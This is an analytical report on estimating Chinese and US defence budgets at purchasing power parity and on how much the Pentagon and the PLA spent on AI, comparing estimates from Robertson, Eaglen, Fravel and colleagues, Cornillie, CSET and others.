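Converting China's defence budget at the general purchasing power parity (PPP) rate raises it by 63%, and about $39 billion of that increase comes from assuming that weapons, like other goods, are cheaper in China. Using separate rates for different kinds of spending raises the budget by 30%, because the value of spending on soldiers doubles while that of spending on equipment shrinks. If equipment stays at the market exchange rate, the total is $217 billion, 41% above the unadjusted figure. These figures are approximate for 2017 because the pay data date from 2023.

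### Robertson's military exchange rate

Peter Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, produced the best-known military PPP estimates. The World Economic Forum's *How much does China spend on its military?* (2015) describes an early calculation by Robertson and Adrian Sin, which put Chinese military spending at 18% of the American level at market exchange rates and 33% at PPP.

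Robertson (2019), in *International Comparisons of Real Military Purchasing Power*, extended the work to 59 countries. His military exchange rate is a weighted geometric average of three others:

*e = w^a × p^b × r^c*

Here *w* is the rate for personnel, *p* the rate for operations and *r* the rate for equipment. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are the average shares of these items in the two countries' military budgets and add up to one. This is a Törnqvist index, which allows for armed forces using more of whatever is cheap. A country with low wages, for example, tends to employ more soldiers.

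To convert China's 2017 military spending to dollars, Robertson combined three conversion rates. He used 1.2 yuan to the dollar for wages, adjusted for workers' schooling, and the general PPP rate of 4.2 for operations. He used the market rate of 6.8 for equipment, so he did not assume that weapons cost less in China. Weighted at about 0.34, 0.35 and 0.32, these gave a combined rate of 3.2 yuan to the dollar. At that rate China's spending was $481 billion, or 79% of the American total, compared with $228 billion, or 38%, at the market rate.

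This result is unusual almost entirely because of the wage rate. Robertson derived it from economy-wide wages because he did not have military pay scales. If the sergeants' rate of 2.7 replaces his 1.2, the formula gives 4.2 yuan to the dollar, and China's spending in 2017 comes to about $365 billion, or 60% of the American level.

Robertson's own later results are close to that. In *Debating defence budgets*, Robertson (2021) found that China's military spending in 2019 was worth 1.62 times its value at market rates, down from 2.11 times in the earlier paper. That implies Chinese spending of about $390 billion and a US-to-China ratio of 1.9. His most recent estimate is that China's real spending was 59% of the American level in 2021. He attributes most of the price advantage to China's much larger number of active personnel.

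Robertson also found that China's total military spending had grown more slowly than people thought, while its equipment spending had grown extremely fast. A working version of the same study, *The Military Rise of China* (2023), estimates that equipment spending has grown 10% a year in real terms since 2010. China's official figures also show a shift towards equipment, which rose from 33% of the defence budget in 2010 to 41% in 2017.

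### The dispute over $711 billion

Some American officials came to believe that China's military spending almost matched America's. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that the Russian and Chinese budgets together exceeded America's "if all the cards are put on the table". Two years later Senator Dan Sullivan put China's spending at about $700 billion.

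In 2024 Mackenzie Eaglen, a defence budget specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reached a similar figure in *China's Hidden Military Spending*. Eaglen started from China's official budget for 2022, adjusted it for prices and then added costs outside the budget.

| 2022 | At the market rate | After Eaglen's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | $68bn | $293bn |
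| Training and maintenance | $76bn | $121bn |
| Equipment | $85bn | $135bn |
| Official budget | $229bn | $549bn |
| Costs outside the budget | | $162bn |
| Total | | $711bn |

China's total is 96% of the $742 billion that Congress gave the Pentagon that year. The largest additions from outside its defence budget were about $46 billion for R&D, $45 billion for the armed police and $21 billion for space.

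Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham, the China specialists whose rates appear in the 2017 example, replied to this and other high estimates. Using their own method, they estimated China's 2024 spending at $471 billion, which they raised to $474 billion in War on the Rocks' *China's Defense Spending* (2024) after the World Bank published new prices. They agree with Eaglen that the official budget leaves out a great deal, and off-budget costs make up 30% of their total.

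Fravel and colleagues object that Eaglen and others add such costs to China's side alone, though the United States also pays for its coast guard and veterans outside the Pentagon's budget. Including those items and the rest of the Department of Homeland Security, they put comparable American spending in 2024 at between $1,229 billion and $1,319 billion, which makes China's spending 36 to 38% of America's. They find a clearer mismatch in *China's Defense Budget in Context* (Bartels 2020), a Heritage Foundation report that put China's spending at 87% of America's. The report subtracted R&D from the American budget but used a Chinese estimate that included extra R&D.

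The principle is right, but their figure of 36% depends heavily on including veterans' spending. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for $369 billion of the American total, and much of that pays for the consequences of past wars. Without the separate veterans' and pension items on either side, China would spend $392 billion and America about $860 billion, so China's spending would be 46% of America's. That is well above 36% but less than half of Eaglen's 96%.

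Soldiers' pay makes the biggest difference to the Chinese total. Eaglen multiplies personnel spending by 4.3, which accounts for $225 billion of the $320 billion that price adjustments add to the official budget. Fravel and colleagues multiply it by 2.1. With their multiplier, Eaglen's total would be about $563 billion. Their multiplier is better supported because they used actual military salaries, while the high estimates relied on wages elsewhere in the economy. However, a comparison of one rank is weak evidence for a whole army.

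The two sides also disagree about how to adjust weapons spending. Eaglen increases the equipment budget by nearly 60%, roughly the general PPP adjustment. Fravel and colleagues reduce it by 23%, because machinery has been more expensive in China than the market exchange rate implies in every World Bank survey since 2005. But those surveys cover ordinary machinery, whose prices may be a poor guide to the cost of a destroyer built in a Chinese shipyard. Fravel and colleagues accept that the market rate would be a reasonable alternative, which would raise their total to about $490 billion. Using the market rate and the lower pay adjustment with Eaglen's figures would give about $513 billion.

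Fravel and colleagues also argue that PPP should compare like with like, and that a Chinese conscript on a two-year term is not equivalent to an American professional. They may be right about the soldiers, but this is an argument about military effectiveness and does not change how many soldiers China's money pays for.

Both sides also argue from the forces China has. Eaglen doubts that an official budget of $236 billion could support the world's largest army and its largest navy by number of ships. Fravel and colleagues answer that a country spending $700 billion a year would have more modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than China does. Neither comparison can establish the size of one year's budget, because countries build up such forces over decades. Eaglen's comparison is still a reason to doubt the official budget, but the evidence about pay and equipment prices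 makes a figure near $500 billion for the early 2020s much easier to defend than one above $700 billion.

### What prices do to the ratio in the 2010s

Applying the different price adjustments to SIPRI's revised total for 2019 gives the following ratios.

| Price adjustment | China, 2019 | US spending divided by China's |
|---|---|---|
| None (market rate) | $240bn | 3.1 |
| 1.4 times, Fravel and colleagues (for 2024) | $336bn | 2.2 |
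| 1.62 times, Robertson (for 2019) | $389bn | 1.9 |
| 2.11 times, Robertson (for 2017, since revised) | $506bn | 1.4 |

The most reasonable estimate is that the United States was spending about twice as much as China in real terms at the end of the decade, a much smaller lead than the usual comparison suggests. The ratios here use SIPRI's count of American spending, which excludes most of the veterans' costs that Fravel and colleagues include.

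Adjusting for prices also makes the fall in the ratio less steep, because China's price advantage shrank as the country grew richer. By the World Bank's general PPP measure, a yuan bought 1.9 times as much as the market rate implied in 2011 and 1.6 times as much in 2017. Between those years the ratio fell by about half at market rates, from 6.0 to 3.1, and by about 40% with general PPP, from 3.2 to 1.9. Market rates therefore overstate both the American lead in 2011 and how much of it China closed in the following years. General PPP overcorrects for weapons in both years, but using the machinery rate for equipment would not reverse the trend, since China's position worsened on that measure too.

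### What annual spending cannot show

Annual totals leave out the weapons that earlier budgets paid for, and the two arsenals differ in age. Between 2010 and 2017 China's official budgets included about 2.4 trillion yuan for equipment, half of it in the final three years. Much of what the PLA had bought was therefore new, while a large part of the American arsenal dated from earlier decades. Older equipment costs more to maintain, and Fravel and colleagues describe an American debate over whether to retire ageing combat aircraft and spend the savings on replacements.

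China also has the advantage of location. Eaglen points out that American forces, which are divided between several regions, nearly always play an "away game". China would have this advantage whether it spent $240 billion or $711 billion, so it isn't evidence for the higher estimate.

Military spending can also be wasted or go to things with little military value. Robertson stresses that his figures measure what armed forces buy, not what they can do, and cites the collapse of the Afghan National Army as a warning against judging a force by its funding. China's defence budget pays for some disaster relief, which civilian agencies are supposed to reimburse, and for offices, assistants and special hospital access for retired senior officers.

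## What the Pentagon spent on AI

At the end of the 2010s, the Pentagon spent a tiny share of its roughly $650 billion annual budget on AI. This spending is harder to measure than either country's total military spending. Published figures for fiscal year 2020, which began in October 2019, range from $0.9 billion to $7.9 billion, mostly because analysts counted different things.

Military AI spending is defence money used to research, develop or buy AI. The Pentagon's accounts do not list it in one place. The Pentagon divides research funds into programme elements, the largest units in its detailed research budget, and in 2019 it had no separate element for AI. The Congressional Research Service found AI money under general headings such as high-performance computing, and inside the budgets of larger systems with an AI component. It also warned that a dedicated heading might only make the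 figures look more precise than they were, since officials would still have to judge how much of a mixed project was AI.

### Four boundaries

Estimates of Pentagon AI spending depend most on whether they include autonomy. In *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, a study for the federal spending analysis company Bloomberg Government, Cornillie searched the Pentagon's research request. Activities that mentioned AI or a closely related term came to $4.0 billion. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" to the search raised the total to $7.9 billion. The Pentagon's own budget summary for the same year listed $927 million for AI and, separately, $3.7 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Counting both as AI makes the official figure about five times as large.

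Most counts of Pentagon AI spending cover only RDT&E, the research, development, test and evaluation budget, and leave out procurement, which pays for finished equipment. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* covers both and gives a total of $20.9 billion for fiscal 2025. According to Inside Defense, Cornillie found that the Pentagon committed $973 million to AI contracts in fiscal 2019 and projected $1.4 billion for 2020. Cornillie's figure for 2020 research requests was $4.0 billion. Contracts cover only work that the Pentagon pays outsiders to do, and a request is money it has asked for but may not receive.

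Deltek's total is high partly because it counts the full cost of programmes that have something to do with AI. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a CSET study by Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), describes an extreme case, the Air Force's University Research Initiatives programme. The programme supports academic work on many subjects, including nanotechnology, sensor networks and AI, and cost $481 million over fiscal 2018 to 2020. Counting whole programmes adds all of that to AI spending, while counting only the parts whose descriptions mention AI adds nothing, because none of the six parts' descriptions did.

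All these counts rely on unclassified records, so the true totals are higher, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. Cornillie also used the term "black boxes" for agreements that the Pentagon makes through industry consortia, which publish little about where the money goes.

### Govini's $7.4 billion

The largest early figure for Pentagon AI spending, $7.4 billion in fiscal 2017, also included big data and cloud computing. Govini, a data company, calculated it from unclassified contracts. Corrin (2017) reported the result that December in *DoD spent $7.4 billion on big data, AI and the cloud*. AI accounted for 33% of the total, or $2.4 billion, big data for 48% and cloud computing for 19%.

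Even the AI third is loosely defined. The table lists what it includes, according to Govini's *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence, Big Data and Cloud Taxonomy*.

| Govini's AI category, fiscal 2017 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 558 |
| Computer vision | 492 |
| Modelling and simulation | 298 |
| Supercomputing | 258 |
| Deep learning | 238 |
| Machine learning | 196 |
| Brain-inspired computing | 98 |
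| Virtual agents | 98 |
| Natural language processing | 83 |
| Quantum computing | 69 |
| Data mining | 48 |
| Total | 2,436 |

Virtual reality, the largest item, consisted mainly of battle simulation and training. Without it, modelling and the three kinds of advanced computing, the total falls to about $1.2 billion. That is still a generous estimate of AI spending, because computer vision included research on better cameras as well as on software that interprets their pictures.

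Govini's figures are more useful for the trend. AI contracts grew by 14.5% a year from fiscal 2012, roughly doubling in five years, and accounted for about two thirds of the growth in the $7.4 billion total. Big data contracts grew by less than 1% a year. Some of the AI growth came from a one-year jump in advanced computing, where spending rose by 86% in fiscal 2017, largely because of supercomputers.

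Robert Work, who had left office by then, wrote the foreword. He presented the data as a test of whether the Pentagon was "putting its money where its mouth is". He also pressed for more research on AI and warned that the United States would either lead a military revolution or "fall victim to it".

### The apparent tripling in fiscal 2020

Cornillie searched the Pentagon's budget requests for five terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, neural network and predictive analytics. The terms matched 123 budget activities worth $1.4 billion in the request for fiscal 2019 and 346 worth $4.0 billion in the request for fiscal 2020. On this measure, the Pentagon's requested AI research budget nearly tripled in a year.

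Cornillie doubted that the increase was real. New activities, including $209 million for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), accounted for only about $1 billion of it. The other 254 activities already existed. More than 70 of them had no recognisable AI content in the 2019 request, but their 2020 descriptions used AI terms. Cornillie called this possible "AI-washing", in which officials relabel existing work to attract money available for AI.

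The number of relabelled activities may be higher still. Only 123 activities matched the search in 2019, so at least 131 of the 254 older ones must have entered the count in 2020. Some descriptions probably changed because the work had changed. For example, a team that had been analysing maintenance data with conventional statistics might have started using machine learning. But even in such cases, the search adds the activity's entire budget to the AI total, including the amount the team was already spending before it used AI.

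### The Pentagon's own line and DARPA's pledge

The Pentagon's reported unclassified AI investment rose by about half, from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $927 million in fiscal 2020. The department linked the 2020 money to the JAIC and Project Maven. Maven received $221 million that year and the request for the JAIC was $209 million, a combined $430 million, or less than half of the total.

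The Pentagon's AI request fell to about $800 million for fiscal 2021, and its request for the JAIC fell by nearly 37%, according to *Investing in Great-Power Competition* (2020) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon explained that Congress had cut the JAIC's funding by $25 million the year before and that some JAIC projects had moved elsewhere. CNAS thought the department should have been increasing the funding anyway.

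A fall in a central AI budget may not mean that the Pentagon is spending less on AI, because a project can move from the JAIC to one of the armed services and continue there. CNAS expected something similar with Maven, whose budget was due to rise to $250 million in fiscal 2021 and then shrink sharply, probably because the services would take over its costs.

The best-known promise of the period was DARPA's AI Next initiative, which was to spend $2 billion on more than 20 programmes over five years. That total is twice the Pentagon's whole AI budget line for 2020, but it averages $400 million a year. The JAIC's planned budget was $1.75 billion over six years, or about $290 million a year.

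### CSET's budget study

Konaev and colleagues set out to show how much estimates of the Pentagon's AI spending depend on the method. They used the fiscal 2020 justification books, in which the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA explain their research requests to Congress, but examined only the science and technology portion, which runs from basic research to early field tests. Most of the money goes to later stages, when engineers develop a finished system or upgrade one already in service. Science and technology made up about 13% of the fiscal 2021 RDT&E request, by CNAS's figures.

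The books describe the work at three levels. The study covered 143 programme elements, which contain 674 projects and, within those, 2,312 components. Konaev and colleagues searched the descriptions at each level for two lists of keywords. The AI list had about a hundred terms, including "neural network" and "speech recognition", compared with Cornillie's five. The autonomy list included "unmanned", "robot", "swarm" and "human-machine teaming".

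| Level | Searched | AI | Autonomy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme elements | 143 | 13 | 44 | 9 |
| Projects | 674 | 62 | 201 | 36 |
| Components | 2,312 | 287 | 789 | 198 |

They then added up the money in three ways. The component estimate is the sum of all matching components. It comes closest to the actual work, but it misses projects whose costs are not published at that level. The programme element estimate is the sum of all matching elements, including everything inside them. The maximum estimate is the programme element estimate plus matching projects from the other elements and matching components from projects that did not match.

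Suppose the general description of a $100 million programme element does not mention AI, but the description of one of its projects, worth $30 million, does. Components worth $10 million within that project also mention AI, as does a $5 million component of another project. The component estimate is $15 million, the programme element estimate is zero, and the maximum is $35 million.

The study gives its results for AI by organisation. Adding them up produces the totals in the last two rows.

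| AI research, fiscal 2018–2020 ($ million) | By component | By programme element | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 1,586 | 3,110 | 4,200 |
| Navy | 2,465 | 1,417 | 3,655 |
| Army | 1,194 | 896 | 2,227 |
| Air Force | 642 | 481 | 1,482 |
| Total | 5,887 | 5,904 | 11,564 |
| Average per year | 1,962 | 1,968 | 3,855 |

The Pentagon's early-stage research on AI thus came to between $2.0 billion and $3.9 billion a year. The first two totals are almost identical only because the differences between their components happen to cancel out. DARPA's figure doubles between the first column and the second, while the Navy's falls by more than 40%.

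Three large basic research programmes show why the higher estimates are too high. The Navy's and DARPA's Defense Research Sciences programmes and the Air Force's University Research Initiatives together cost $3.2 billion over the three years. Components that mention AI made up $1.3 billion of that, with $846 million in the Navy's programme, $483 million in DARPA's and none in the Air Force's. The other 58% went to work with no visible connection to AI. Early-stage AI research therefore probably cost closer to $2 billion a year than to $4 billion.

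Cornillie's count for fiscal 2020 supports this, with $1.6 billion of AI research for the armed services and $506 million for DARPA, or about $2.1 billion in all for the organisations that the CSET study covered. DARPA's component total in the CSET study averages $529 million a year, so the match there is especially close. Some of the agreement is luck, because Cornillie used far fewer keywords but included the later stages of development. The remaining $1.9 billion of Cornillie's $4.0 billion came from outside the services and DARPA, including $1.3 billion from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

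The two studies differ sharply on growth. By the maximum method, AI research funding rose by only 7% between fiscal 2019 and 2020, from $3.85 billion to $4.14 billion, while Cornillie's total rose by 186%. Konaev and colleagues took the figures for every year from the 2020 budget books, so a programme that acquired an AI label in 2020 also counts in 2018 and 2019, and relabelling cannot produce growth in their series. Their study leaves out central offices such as the JAIC, where some of the real growth took place, but the contrast suggests that much of the increase in Cornillie's total came from relabelling.

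The maximum estimate in the series falls by more than a fifth in fiscal 2021, to $3.2 billion, only because the budget books do not give component costs beyond 2020.

Konaev and colleagues say they are "moderately confident" in the estimates and advise readers to treat them mainly as a sign of priorities. The books' descriptions are short, each service writes them differently, and programme managers had a reason to mention AI even where it played a small part.

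### Why the study's total exceeds the Pentagon's line

Even the lowest CSET estimate is about twice the Pentagon's $927 million. One reason is that the keyword list is broad. The military has worked on AI for more than forty years, and the list covers older techniques such as pattern recognition, image processing and machine translation. The Pentagon's figure seems to include a smaller group of projects that officials chose to present as AI. The CSET estimates also count the full cost of any component that matches even one keyword.

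The two figures also cover partly different spending. The JAIC and Maven belonged to neither the services nor DARPA, so the study excludes their $430 million. Adding it to the component estimate would bring unclassified AI research to about $2.4 billion for fiscal 2020, not counting any later-stage development in the services. A fair estimate for that year is $2 billion to $4 billion. The official figure is too narrow, and Cornillie's $7.9 billion includes much autonomy work that does not involve AI.

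### The overlap with autonomy

More than two thirds of the AI research money also counted as autonomy funding, according to CSET. The share was 48% in the Army, 67% in the Navy, 70% at DARPA and 100% in the Air Force. Applying these percentages to the component totals puts about $4.0 billion of the $5.9 billion in both categories. That leaves $1.9 billion over three years, or roughly $640 million a year, for AI with no stated link to autonomy.

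Autonomy research came to $15.5 billion when counted by component, but only about a quarter of that also counted as AI. Including all autonomy research would raise the component estimate of AI spending from $2.0 billion a year to about $5.8 billion.

Some of the overlap arose because the military wanted drones and driverless vehicles, which need AI to recognise obstacles, combine readings from several sensors and plan a route. For example, the Army's next combat vehicle programme was developing machine learning software to let vehicles manoeuvre by themselves alongside soldiers. Konaev and colleagues conclude that much of the AI research was probably for unmanned systems, and worry that other uses, such as defending computer networks, received too little of it.

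The study's keywords weaken that conclusion. The autonomy list includes "algorithm", "automatic" and "predictive", which could appear in a description of almost any AI project. The AI list also includes "autonomous vehicle" and "autonomous system". A component on algorithms for translating documents would count as autonomy research despite having nothing to do with vehicles. The Air Force's figure of 100% is hard to explain otherwise, since its research also included software for combining sensor data and recognising targets. The study shows that the two fields are difficult to separate in budget documents, but it probably overstates how much AI research was meant for robots and drones.

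### AI beside the whole defence budget

The table compares the figures for fiscal 2020 with the roughly $650 billion that the Department of Defense spent in 2019. The CSET figures are averages for fiscal 2018 to 2020.

| Measure | Amount | Share of $650bn |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's own AI line | $0.93bn | 0.14% |
| AI contracts, Cornillie's projection | $1.4bn | 0.2% |
| CSET, by component | $2.0bn | 0.3% |
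| CSET, maximum | $3.9bn | 0.6% |
| Cornillie, five AI terms | $4.0bn | 0.6% |
| Cornillie, with autonomy terms | $7.9bn | 1.2% |

Every count of AI alone comes to less than 1% of the Pentagon's spending. AI's share of research spending looks larger, as Cornillie's figure of $4.0 billion was 5% of the $79 billion research request. But the Pentagon's chief of research and engineering named hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, as the top research priority. They received $2.6 billion in fiscal 2020, almost three times the official AI budget.

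These shares look small beside speeches that put AI at the centre of American strategy, but they do not prove that the Pentagon neglected it. Software costs less than ships and aircraft, and the commercial sector was already paying for most of the underlying technology. The Congressional Research Service put American venture capital investment in AI in 2018 at $8 billion. Some defence specialists thought it wasteful for the Pentagon to repeat work that companies would take "90% of the way" to a usable military product. Others, including the JAIC's director, John Shanahan, saw a lack of money as an obstacle. The same four boundaries apply to estimates of China's military AI spending, so a comparison means little unless both countries' figures include the same things.

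### Growth since 2019

The sums have since grown much larger. In its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems and $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, although $85 billion of the combined amount depends on a separate spending bill. Maven, which began with six people, has become a general data system called the Maven Smart System. It had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

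## What China's military spent on AI, and how it compares

China's government publishes no figure for military AI spending, so every available number is an outside estimate. The most careful estimates, for 2018 and 2020, range from about $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion a year. A figure of $70 billion also circulated widely in Washington, but it did not refer to China's military.

### The $70 billion claim

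*China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018) reports that Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, who was in charge of intelligence and surveillance on the US Air Force's staff, put "total spending on artificial intelligence systems in China" at $12 billion in 2017 and expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She gave the estimate at a breakfast in Washington on 26 July 2018. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that she contrasted Russia, which had the desire to compete in AI, with China, which had "a lot of purse strings".

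Jamieson's total was for the whole country. She did not limit it to research, the government or the armed forces, so it could include a company buying software or a city buying face-recognition cameras. The Air Force never published its method. The forecast required spending to grow by 80% a year for three years.

Commentators soon treated the $70 billion as government research money. In July 2019 an opinion article in The Hill compared it with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research, which was Cornillie's count for fiscal 2020. This set everything a country spends on AI against one government department's research requests. MIT Technology Review called the number's origin "something of a mystery" and reported that it had nonetheless strengthened the fear in Washington that the United States was losing.

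The $70 billion forecast is not believable as an estimate of government research. China's central and local governments reported spending a combined $63 billion or so on R&D of every kind in 2018. The forecast also exceeds the PLA's official equipment budget for 2017, which Fedasiuk and colleagues put at $64 billion. It might still be right for the whole Chinese economy, but nobody outside the Air Force can check it.

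Allen (2019) gave a more careful version of the high estimate in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*. Allen wrote that Chinese government spending on AI was undisclosed but "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars", and noted that at least two regional governments had each promised to invest 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion. Allen did not give a time period for the total. If it covers several years of promises, it does not conflict with an estimate of a few billion dollars a year.

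### The civilian research estimate

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a paper for CSET, Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to produce a figure for 2018 that readers could check. It covers both civilian and military research. They had no data on how the PLA divided its research money, so they used the AI share from civilian programmes.

They began with the finance ministry's accounts, which list 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) in R&D spending. For basic research, they took grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China as a sample. A keyword search showed that 3.1% of the foundation's grant money in 2018 went to AI. The foundation's own breakdown of its main programme gave 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included.

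For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 projects. Projects that explicitly mentioned AI or intelligent systems accounted for 3% of the money. Adding those described as smart, autonomous or robotic raised the share to 13%. They rounded this down to 10%, because much of the extra money probably paid for hardware. The calls gave no budgets for individual projects, so they assumed that every project within a programme received the same amount.

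Applying these shares to the national totals gives between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion for civilian AI research. Acharya and Arnold had low confidence in the exact figures, but much more confidence that the total was not in the tens of billions. Even $20 billion would have been almost a third of all the R&D money that China's governments reported. The two also thought that Chinese officials were more likely to overstate research spending than to hide it, because the government was pressing them to increase it.

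Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) found much less spending in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses. They identified only $138 million of Chinese spending in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with American civilian AI research. They estimated that AI received 1.0% of the foundation's grants and 0.7% of the key programmes' money. They counted a project only if AI was its main subject under the definition the US government uses for its own budget, which places most robotics in another category.

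Under the stricter rule, $654 million of the American civilian budget for fiscal 2020 counted as AI, while another $319 million of AI research fell into other categories. Because the rule misses such work, Colvin and colleagues described their $138 million as a lower bound. They also doubted that anyone could credibly estimate a national total, since the two programmes with usable records accounted for only about 10% of China's non-defence R&D. Analysts had chosen those programmes partly because they were known to fund AI, so AI may make up a smaller share of the rest of the R&D budget.

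### Guidance funds

China's largest funding promises came through guidance funds, which resemble state-backed venture capital. A central or local government puts in some money and invites private investors, state-owned companies and others to contribute much more. The fund then buys stakes in businesses. By the end of 2018, China had more than a thousand of these funds, with fundraising targets totaling over $1.7 trillion.

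Local governments' announcements are poor evidence of AI spending. In 2018 Tianjin and Shanghai each announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan. Shanghai's fund started operating in August 2019 with a tenth of its target. Hubei province had a general fund with a target of one trillion yuan, about a third of the province's annual economic output. Colvin and colleagues note that some American writers compared Tianjin's promise with annual US federal spending on AI research, although the promised sum was not annual or limited to research, and no one had shown that the money existed.

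Acharya and Arnold estimated how much could actually have reached AI businesses in one year:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Targets of 48 funds with a plausible interest in AI | $628bn |
| Money raised, at no more than a third of the targets | $209bn |
| Money invested in 2018, at 20% a year | about $40bn |
| Share going to AI, at 5 to 20% | $2bn to $8bn |

Colvin and colleagues put the upper limit at $6 billion, using generous assumptions throughout. The 20% rate, for example, came from a national semiconductor fund that invested unusually quickly. These sums are investments in companies, which may spend them on offices or sales staff, so they do not belong in a research total. Including them would also require adding private AI investment on the American side.

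### The military research estimate

To estimate military spending, Acharya and Arnold looked at the unexplained part of the finance ministry's total for science and technology. That total was much larger than the sum of the items the ministry listed, and earlier researchers had concluded that defence agencies spent much of the difference.

| Step, for 2018 | Yuan | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| All government science and technology spending | 832.7bn | $120.7bn |
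| Part with no published purpose | 308.8bn | $44.8bn |
| R&D, at about 60% of that part | 185bn | $27bn |
| AI research, at 1% of R&D | about 1.8bn | $0.3bn |
| AI research, at 10% of R&D | about 19bn | $2.7bn |

Nobody knows how much of the 308.8 billion yuan was military. Acharya and Arnold counted all of it as military to find an upper limit, though they considered this "highly unlikely" to be true. They made the same assumption for the low end of their range, $0.3 billion, and changed only the AI share, so actual spending could have been lower.

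Most of the unexplained money belonged to local governments. The method comes from a 2014 article by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, who applied it only to the central government. In 2018 the unexplained central money was 88 billion yuan. If that were the whole military share, defence R&D would be about $7.7 billion and AI research between $0.08 billion and $0.8 billion. Acharya and Arnold included local money partly because using the central figure alone would mean that military science spending had fallen from the 106 billion yuan Sun and Cao estimated for 2011. That is a fair reason to include some local money, but it does not show how much. Their breakdown is also faulty, because it lists 300 billion yuan of local money, which added to the central 88 billion far exceeds the total of 308.8 billion.

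The $27 billion figure for military R&D looks high but possible when compared with two other estimates. Sun and Cao's figure for 2011 was 60.9 billion yuan, so spending would have had to triple in seven years to reach $27 billion. If it had grown as fast as the public R&D that China reports to the OECD, it would have reached about 140 billion yuan, or $20.5 billion, which would lower the ceiling for AI to about $2 billion. SIPRI's estimate of military R&D outside the defence budget, 172.6 billion yuan in 2019, is closer to Acharya and Arnold's figure, but it is also uncertain.

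There is even less evidence for the AI share. Each percentage point adds about $270 million to the estimate, and Acharya and Arnold chose 1 to 10% because they had no evidence that the PLA differed from civilian agencies. The PLA may have spent a larger share on AI, given how much its leaders talked about it. But Colvin and colleagues found shares of 0.7 to 1.0% in civilian programmes. Those shares would put military AI research at $200 million to $300 million, even if all the unexplained money were military.

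The estimate also leaves out purchases of finished equipment and any research the PLA funded from its official defence budget. Acharya and Arnold gave it a rating of "very low certainty". It is good evidence against very large figures, but weak evidence of where in the range actual spending fell.

After the paper appeared, MIT Technology Review suggested that the United States might be outspending China on military AI, because most of the American government's AI research money went to defence. It later revised its article to be more cautious about the Chinese military figures.

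### Counting the PLA's contracts

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units, state-owned arms companies and military research institutes published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. The notices included 18,354 public awards of equipment contracts, for goods ranging from toilet seats to combat drones.

A search of the contract names for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "automatic" and "learning", found 523 matches. Removing 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education, left 343, or 1.9% of the public awards.

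To convert this to dollars, they estimated the PLA's equipment budget. Equipment took 41% of the official defence budget in 2017, the last year with a breakdown. They applied that share to the 2021 budget of $209 billion, which gave about $86 billion for equipment. At 1.9% of that, AI would account for $1.6 billion.

This calculation assumes that 1.9% of the contracts accounted for 1.9% of the money. That would be right only if AI contracts were as large, on average, as everything else in the equipment budget, which also pays for warships, missiles and fighter aircraft. The AI contracts were tiny. Published prices for 205 of the 343 total about $49 million, an average of $240,000 each. They range from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform for managing drone data. If the other 138 contracts cost the same on average, all 343 were worth about $82 million, equivalent to roughly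 $120 million over a full year.

Fedasiuk and colleagues call their $1.6 billion estimate a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much AI money goes to research instead of purchases. About a quarter of the notices they collected were classified. These are good reasons to think the contracts they could see are only a small part of the total, but they do not show that the total is at least $1.6 billion. That estimate is already 13 times the value of the visible contracts, and its size depends on an untested assumption about the rest.

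The result also depends on whose contracts are counted. The PLA's service branches awarded 3,726 of the 18,354 contracts, and about one in 20 of theirs involved AI. Among the other buyers, mostly state-owned companies, the rate was closer to one in 100. A company buying parts for a missile is not spending the PLA's equipment budget directly, so the service branches' rate is arguably better to use.

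| Calculation | AI purchases per year |
|---|---|
| As published, 1.9% of $86bn | $1.6bn |
| Same share, with the official defence budget for 2019 | $1.3bn |
| Without contracts for vehicles | $1.0bn |
| Using the service branches' share, about 5% | $4.3bn |
| Visible contracts only, at their average price | $0.12bn |

The contracts are more informative about what the PLA wanted. Intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, accounted for 121 of them, or 35%. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. The PLA's ground force ordered $900,000 worth of "drone swarm targets", and other units bought software to analyse satellite images, translate foreign documents and predict equipment faults. Project Maven and the JAIC had started with some of the same tasks.

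Sellers and buyers described almost all the vehicles as "intelligent", but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell how many used machine learning. Some may have been ordinary remote-controlled drones. Cornillie had a similar difficulty with the Pentagon's budget.

### Was Chinese spending "on par" with American spending?

Fedasiuk and colleagues put the PLA's annual AI spending between their own estimate of $1.6 billion and Acharya and Arnold's upper limit of $2.7 billion. They cited studies that put the Pentagon's AI spending in 2020 at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, and concluded that the PLA's spending was "likely on par". CSET described the two as roughly equivalent in its summary of the work. The press went a little further, with the South China Morning Post publishing an article titled *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*.

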